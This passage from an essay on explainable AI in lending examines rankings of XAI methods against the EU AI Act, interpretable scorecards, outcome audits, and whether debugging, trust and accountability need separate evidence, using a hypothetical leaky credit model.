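Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, went on to rank ten methods. They rated each from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, then combined the properties that they considered relevant to each article of the Act. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, they gave equal weight to faithfulness, robustness and brevity. Within robustness, resistance to manipulation counted half as much as stability. SHAP's score was

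$$\frac13\left(\frac{5+5}{2\cdot5}+\frac{4+0.5\cdot4}{1.5\cdot5}+\frac35\right)=\frac{1+0.8+0.6}{3}=0.8,$$

the highest of all. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68. By the same formula, LIME gets 0.4 and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, 0.67.

These figures look more precise than they are. ChatGPT proposed the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change which methods scored highest, but they did not test how much the ranking depends on the ratings. They state that a high score does not prove compliance.

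For the refused loan, one attribution puts the refusal down to income and another to missed payments. Both are exact Shapley values, so both would receive SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness, and the ranking would not help the lender or a supervisor choose between them. The rating of 4 for stability applies to a fixed model and input, so it does not cover the changes that Lin and Wang found after retraining. Sovrano and colleagues also left out interpretable models that make the decision themselves, although these might be the simplest way to comply.

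### Using a model that people can read

Following Rudin's advice to avoid black-box models in high-stakes decisions would remove several of these problems. A lender using a model like the two-term formula does not need LIME or SHAP to find out what the model did. The lender can tell the applicant that she got 60 points for her income, lost 40 for missed payments and needed 50. She can check the arithmetic, and a supervisor can see that no other feature played a part.

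The theorem of Günther and colleagues also supports this. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple, and prove a version of this for tabular data, the kind that lenders use. A lender that must simplify its model to make the explanations useful may do just as well to publish the model's rules.

Scorecards and other interpretable models remain common in regulated lending because they are easy to audit, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025). The paper cites research in which such models performed very well in finance, although they may lose accuracy on complicated data with many features. The 20 finance professionals interviewed for the paper regarded accuracy and legal compliance as indispensable, and would consider a system that lacked either a liability, however transparent it was. It would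 therefore be hard to persuade them to adopt an interpretable model that predicts noticeably worse.

Even when a model is readable, there is still a choice about which reasons to call the main ones. Anyone can read the formula in the example, but its main reason still changed with the reference point. With a readable formula, though, the lender can show the whole calculation, so the applicant does not depend on the lender's selection. A scorecard with 50 entries would be harder to take in, and the lender would again have to pick out a few. Górski adds that even interpretable models usually require some expertise. A lender might also object that publishing its scorecard would give away a trade secret or help applicants manipulate their scores.

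### Auditing the outcomes

A supervisor can also judge a lender by its decisions, whatever reasons it gives. The supervisor could compare refusal rates between groups with similar finances, check how many accepted borrowers repaid, or submit test applications that differ only in postcode. If the test applications get different results, the lender cannot remove the difference by choosing another reference point. Bordt and colleagues likewise suggest that other mechanisms can often achieve the aims of requiring explanations better.

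Such audits cannot establish whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. They can also miss individual errors, such as a stranger's missed payments recorded in an applicant's file. Huang and Grote object that relying entirely on independent bodies to certify models, much as regulators approve medicines, would exclude the people affected from the process.

The legal weight of an audit also depends on the country. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The regulation still forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. An American supervisor who relies on the regulation therefore needs evidence of how the lender made its decisions, as well as a difference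 in refusal rates. If the model takes the protected characteristic as an input, the supervisor can change only that input and see whether the decision changes, without calculating attribution scores.

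## The argument that debugging, trust and accountability are separate purposes

A refused applicant, the lender's engineers and a supervisor may all ask why a model turned down a loan, but an answer that helps one of them can be useless to another. Several researchers have therefore argued that debugging, trust and accountability are separate purposes. In full, the argument runs:

1. The people who receive explanations ask different questions.
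2. Success means something different for each purpose. A developer corrects a fault, a user relies on the model appropriately, and an organisation justifies its decision or has to overturn it.
3. An explanation can succeed at one purpose and fail at another.
4. Evidence that explanations serve one purpose is therefore no evidence that they serve another, and each use needs evidence of its own.

Mittelstadt and colleagues remarked in 2019 that lawyers, regulators and engineers all agree that explainable AI is important, but few of them check what the others mean by it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that does not slow down for a cyclist. To find the fault, an engineer needs a detailed record of the car's decisions, which the driver would not have time to use. She only needs to know that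 the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake, but that warning would not give the engineer enough information to debug the car.

In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not creditworthy?" An explanation of the model answers only the first question, though an applicant may take it as an answer to both. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) concludes that the right method depends on what someone wants explained, to whom and why.

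For the different measures of success, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a formal definition in the case of debugging. The developer studies the explanations and produces a corrected model $a$, whose value is its accuracy on new cases $x$ with correct answers $y$:

$$u(a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{a(x)=y\}\bigr].$$

The new cases must be free of the fault, because removing a leak lowers accuracy on data that still contain it. The formula does not measure what a user believes or whether an applicant can contest a decision. Trust and accountability need other measures, such as how many wrong predictions users reject, or how many people with good grounds get a decision overturned.

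There is some experimental evidence that explanations can help people with one task without helping them with another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. Participants who received contrastive explanations, which say why the vehicle did one thing instead of another, understood it no better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations. But they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. Judging who was responsible in an experiment is much simpler than holding a company to account, so this is only indirect evidence about the law.

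### Who uses explanations inside companies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose organisations did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Engineers were by far the most common audience, and they mostly used explanations to check models before deployment. Of the eight uses the paper lists in detail, five were for engineers, the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none was for the people affected by the decisions.

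The organisations judged explanations for those loan officers, analysts and moderators by completeness, a mathematical property of the scores. Completeness does not measure whether a loan officer makes better decisions with an explanation than without one.

An insurer in the study tried to use one method for a new audience, drivers, by showing them which past customers had most influenced their premiums. It expected the method to pick out similar drivers, but the method was too slow and often picked out highly unusual drivers who influenced everyone's predictions. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the method might be more useful for finding outliers, so the output that didn't help customers could have helped an engineer clean the data.

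The interviewees had several reasons for not showing explanations to customers. Explanations often disagreed with experts' understanding, partly because they reflected spurious correlations, and some could reveal private information. An engineer would treat a spurious correlation as a fault to correct, but a customer would see only a bad reason for a decision.

These interviews show who used explanations, not how well they worked. Most of the organisations that used them belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably not typical. Newer studies broadly agree about developers but show more variation elsewhere:

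- In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), developers mainly used attributions to improve models, while some people who worked with finished systems used them little or not at all. One had seen heat maps of lungs but still didn't know why the model had chosen one diagnosis over another.
- Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty wanted explanations to reveal patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model. Only three mentioned regulation. Respondents could choose several goals.
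- Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 people at nine news organisations about software that recommends articles. No organisation reported using explanation algorithms. Engineers mostly debugged by hand, and three organisations had dashboards that helped them discuss recommendations with editors.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 per cent of the firms surveyed used AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* adds that 81 per cent of the firms using AI used an explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. These figures do not show whether the explanations helped anyone.

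Engineers may also be the main audience simply because they have access to the model and the software. But skill with these tools does not guarantee an explanation that suits other people. In the experiment reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers had to design explanations for end users. Most could produce competent technical explanations, but they often failed to consider how people would use them.

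### One credit model and three explanations

A hypothetical credit model shows how the purposes can differ. A lender trains it on past customers to predict who will default. One column in the data records whether the lender's collections department has ever called the customer. The department calls only people who have already fallen behind on their loans, so the column leaks information about who defaulted. New applicants have never received such a call.

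The model adds up risk points and refuses anyone with 30 or more. The last column shows the points each applicant would get if the lender removed the leak and retrained the model.

| Feature | Points with the leak | Points without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Call from collections | 60 | Not used |
| Each missed payment to another lender | 10 | 15 |
| High debts for the applicant's income | 20 | 35 |

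The leaked column predicts default so well in the training data that the model gives too little weight to debts and missed payments. It therefore underestimates the risk that new applicants will default.

An engineer plots the average size of each feature's Shapley value over the past customers. A fifth of them had received a call from collections, so calls add an average of 12 points per customer. The feature's Shapley value is +48 for customers who had a call and −12 for the others, and its average size is 0.2 × 48 + 0.8 × 12 = 19.2 points. If three in ten customers had high debts, the same calculation gives 8.4 points for debts, so calls stand out in the plot. The engineer knows when the department makes these calls, checks the dates and confirms the leak.

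A loan officer is considering a man with high debts and no missed payments. The model gives him 20 points and recommends the loan. A fluent summary describes him as low-risk because he has missed no payments and has never needed a call from collections. Both statements are true, and both features lowered his score compared with the average past customer. But no new applicant has ever needed a call from collections, so that fact doesn't distinguish him from other applicants. The retrained model would give him 35 points and refuse the loan. If the summary persuades the officer to approve it, her trust has increased but her reliance on the model is less appropriate.

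Finally, the lender refuses a woman whose two missed payments and high debts give her 40 points. Her notice lists both as reasons. They are correct, because no other feature gave her points, and she can check both entries for errors. The notice also meets the American requirement that reasons describe the factors the lender actually scored. The retrained model would refuse her too, with 65 points.

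The lender's refusal notices will not expose the leak, however many it sends, because calls from collections never count against a new applicant and people the lender wrongly accepts get no notice. The engineer's plot would not show the woman why she was refused or help the officer decide about the man.

The summary reassures the officer without helping her, so it succeeds only if the goal is to increase trust. A better explanation could help her judge when to rely on the model, even if the leak remained. For example, it could link each missed payment to the bank statement that records it, so she notices when a payment belongs to someone else.

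This example shows that an explanation can succeed at one purpose and fail at another, but not how often this happens. Experiments with planted flaws and experiments on users' reliance are better evidence of frequency, because they measure what people do with explanations.

### Whether faithfulness is a shared foundation

Someone could object that all three purposes need faithful explanations. Shanklin and colleagues observe that an unfaithful explanation could send a developer after the wrong fault, lead a doctor to rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons, or let a lender hide why it refused a loan. A method that succeeds at debugging is more likely to be faithful, and that should count in its favour for the other two purposes.

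The objection is correct as far as it goes. Suppose that 60 of 100 explanation tools are faithful, and that a test with a planted leak passes 54 of these and 10 of the other 40. Suppose also that 75 per cent of the faithful tools would produce accurate refusal notices, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, whether or not they pass the test. Before the test, a randomly chosen tool has a 49 per cent chance of producing accurate notices. For a tool that passes, the chance is

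$$\frac{54\times0.75+10\times0.10}{64}\approx 65\%.$$

The test result is therefore evidence about refusal notices, but a lender that relied on it alone would have about a one in three chance of sending inaccurate ones.

Faithfulness also requires different things for different purposes. Shanklin and colleagues write eight existing tests of it in a common form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr].$$

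Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ determines which comparisons to make, $\ell$ scores the model's response in each comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, for example by averaging. Existing tests use different $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$, and only the purpose of the explanation can justify one choice over another.

The choice of comparison determines whether the leak in the credit model is visible. The engineer compares past customers with their average, and calls from collections get the largest scores. A refusal notice should compare the woman with someone who only just qualified. Both are new applicants who have never received a call, so calls get a score of exactly zero and the leak doesn't show, even though both calculations are faithful to the model.

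Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness usually necessary but rarely sufficient. A heat map can correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found in a mammogram and still not help her decide on a diagnosis or treatment. Like Fok and Weld, they accept that a user may not need a faithful explanation to decide whether to rely on a single output.

### Whether regulators need debugging evidence too

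The line between debugging and accountability is also less clear than the argument implies. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, compares laws and guidelines that use explanations in different ways. American credit law required reasons for individual refusals, while the 2011 guidance on model risk called for banks to test whether their models were sound. It recommended a variety of tests because a single one is rarely enough. O'Shaughnessy thinks explanations suit this approach well, since several inconclusive results can together support a judgment about a model.

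The data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed at financial firms wanted explanations for the same reason. Their internal auditors check, for instance, whether a small change in the input causes an unexpectedly large change in the output. Beaudouin and colleagues also expect engineering and legal requirements to lead to some of the same tools. In the credit example, a supervisor could use the engineer's plot to find the leak.

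A duty to explain decisions can also prevent faults. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at a lender who said the duty makes developers ask whether they are comfortable "telling the world that this is what you're relying on". That question might lead a developer to remove postcode from a model's inputs. It would be less likely to catch the leak in the example, because a call from collections sounds like a respectable reason to refuse a loan.

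Debugging and accountability overlap, but a supervisor needs more assurance than an engineer, who can trust her own plot. The supervisor has to make sure that the plot describes the model in use and that the lender did not choose the data to make the model look good. O'Shaughnessy argues that if only the developers see the explanations, they supply the evidence, judge it and decide what to do about it.

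Bordt and colleagues classify situations mainly by whether this conflict of interest exists. They call a situation cooperative if everyone wants the system to work well, as in debugging or when a company develops a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. They call a refused loan adversarial. On this view, the doctors' situation resembles the engineers' more than the applicant's, even though doctors and engineers ask different questions. They are right that incentives matter, but cooperation does not make an explanation useful. A company can want to help doctors and still give them heat maps that do not improve their decisions.

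### Whether accountability produces warranted trust

If supervisors hold a lender to account, its loan officers may have good reason to trust its model. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reviews research that supports this connection. Accountability can increase trust by improving an organisation's performance, and it can also signal competence.

In the credit example, a supervisor might discover the leak and order the lender to retrain the model. The loan officer would then have more reason to trust the model because it had improved, even if she never saw an explanation. She would still need other evidence to judge whether it was right about a particular applicant.

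The signal can also mislead, since thousands of correct refusal notices might convince people that the lender had its model under control while the leak remained. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that explanations of single decisions are not evidence that a model as a whole is trustworthy. Policy documents often mention these aims together. For instance, *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, calls explainability essential for accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust. That may be true of explainability in general, but a bank still has to find out which explanation serves which aim.

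### Whether three purposes are enough

Other researchers divide the purposes more finely. Martens and colleagues list five: encouraging people to adopt a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing mistakes in individual cases, improving the model, and long-term learning. Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that might all seem to belong to accountability: advising people, helping them contest a decision, and justifying the use of a model. A lender could succeed at one of these three and fail at the others.

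Scientific discovery does not fit any of the three purposes well. Its requirements differ from those of debugging, since a biologist may want an attribution to credit genes that the model did not use. It is not a marginal use either, since finding patterns in data was one of the two most common goals in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

Debugging itself can serve more than one purpose. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates explaining how to avoid a failure from explaining how to reproduce it. Engineers may want the second kind of explanation when a failure is rare. If a vehicle crashes only when its tyres are worn and the road is wet, replacing the tyres is enough to prevent the crash, but reproducing it requires both conditions.

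These objections show that three purposes are too few, but they strengthen the case for testing each use separately. However, if each person and question counted as a new purpose, a study of one use would be worthless for every other. A reasonable solution is to group uses for which the same result would count as success. An engineer and a supervisor who are both looking for leaks would then share a purpose, but an applicant checking her payment record would have a different one.

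### The version of the claim that survives

Success at one purpose can be evidence of success at another, so the strong version of the argument is false. A method that finds a planted leak is more likely to be faithful, and faithfulness also matters for refusal notices. Supervisors can use engineers' findings, and effective supervision can make a model more deserving of trust.

The argument still holds in a weaker form, because success at one purpose is limited evidence of success at another and cannot replace a test of the intended use. A lender that wants explanations to help its loan officers has to measure whether the officers make better decisions with them, even if its engineers have already used the same method to find a leak. Such tests seem to be rare. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted explanations to increase trust, but only four had evaluated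 their explanations with a user study.
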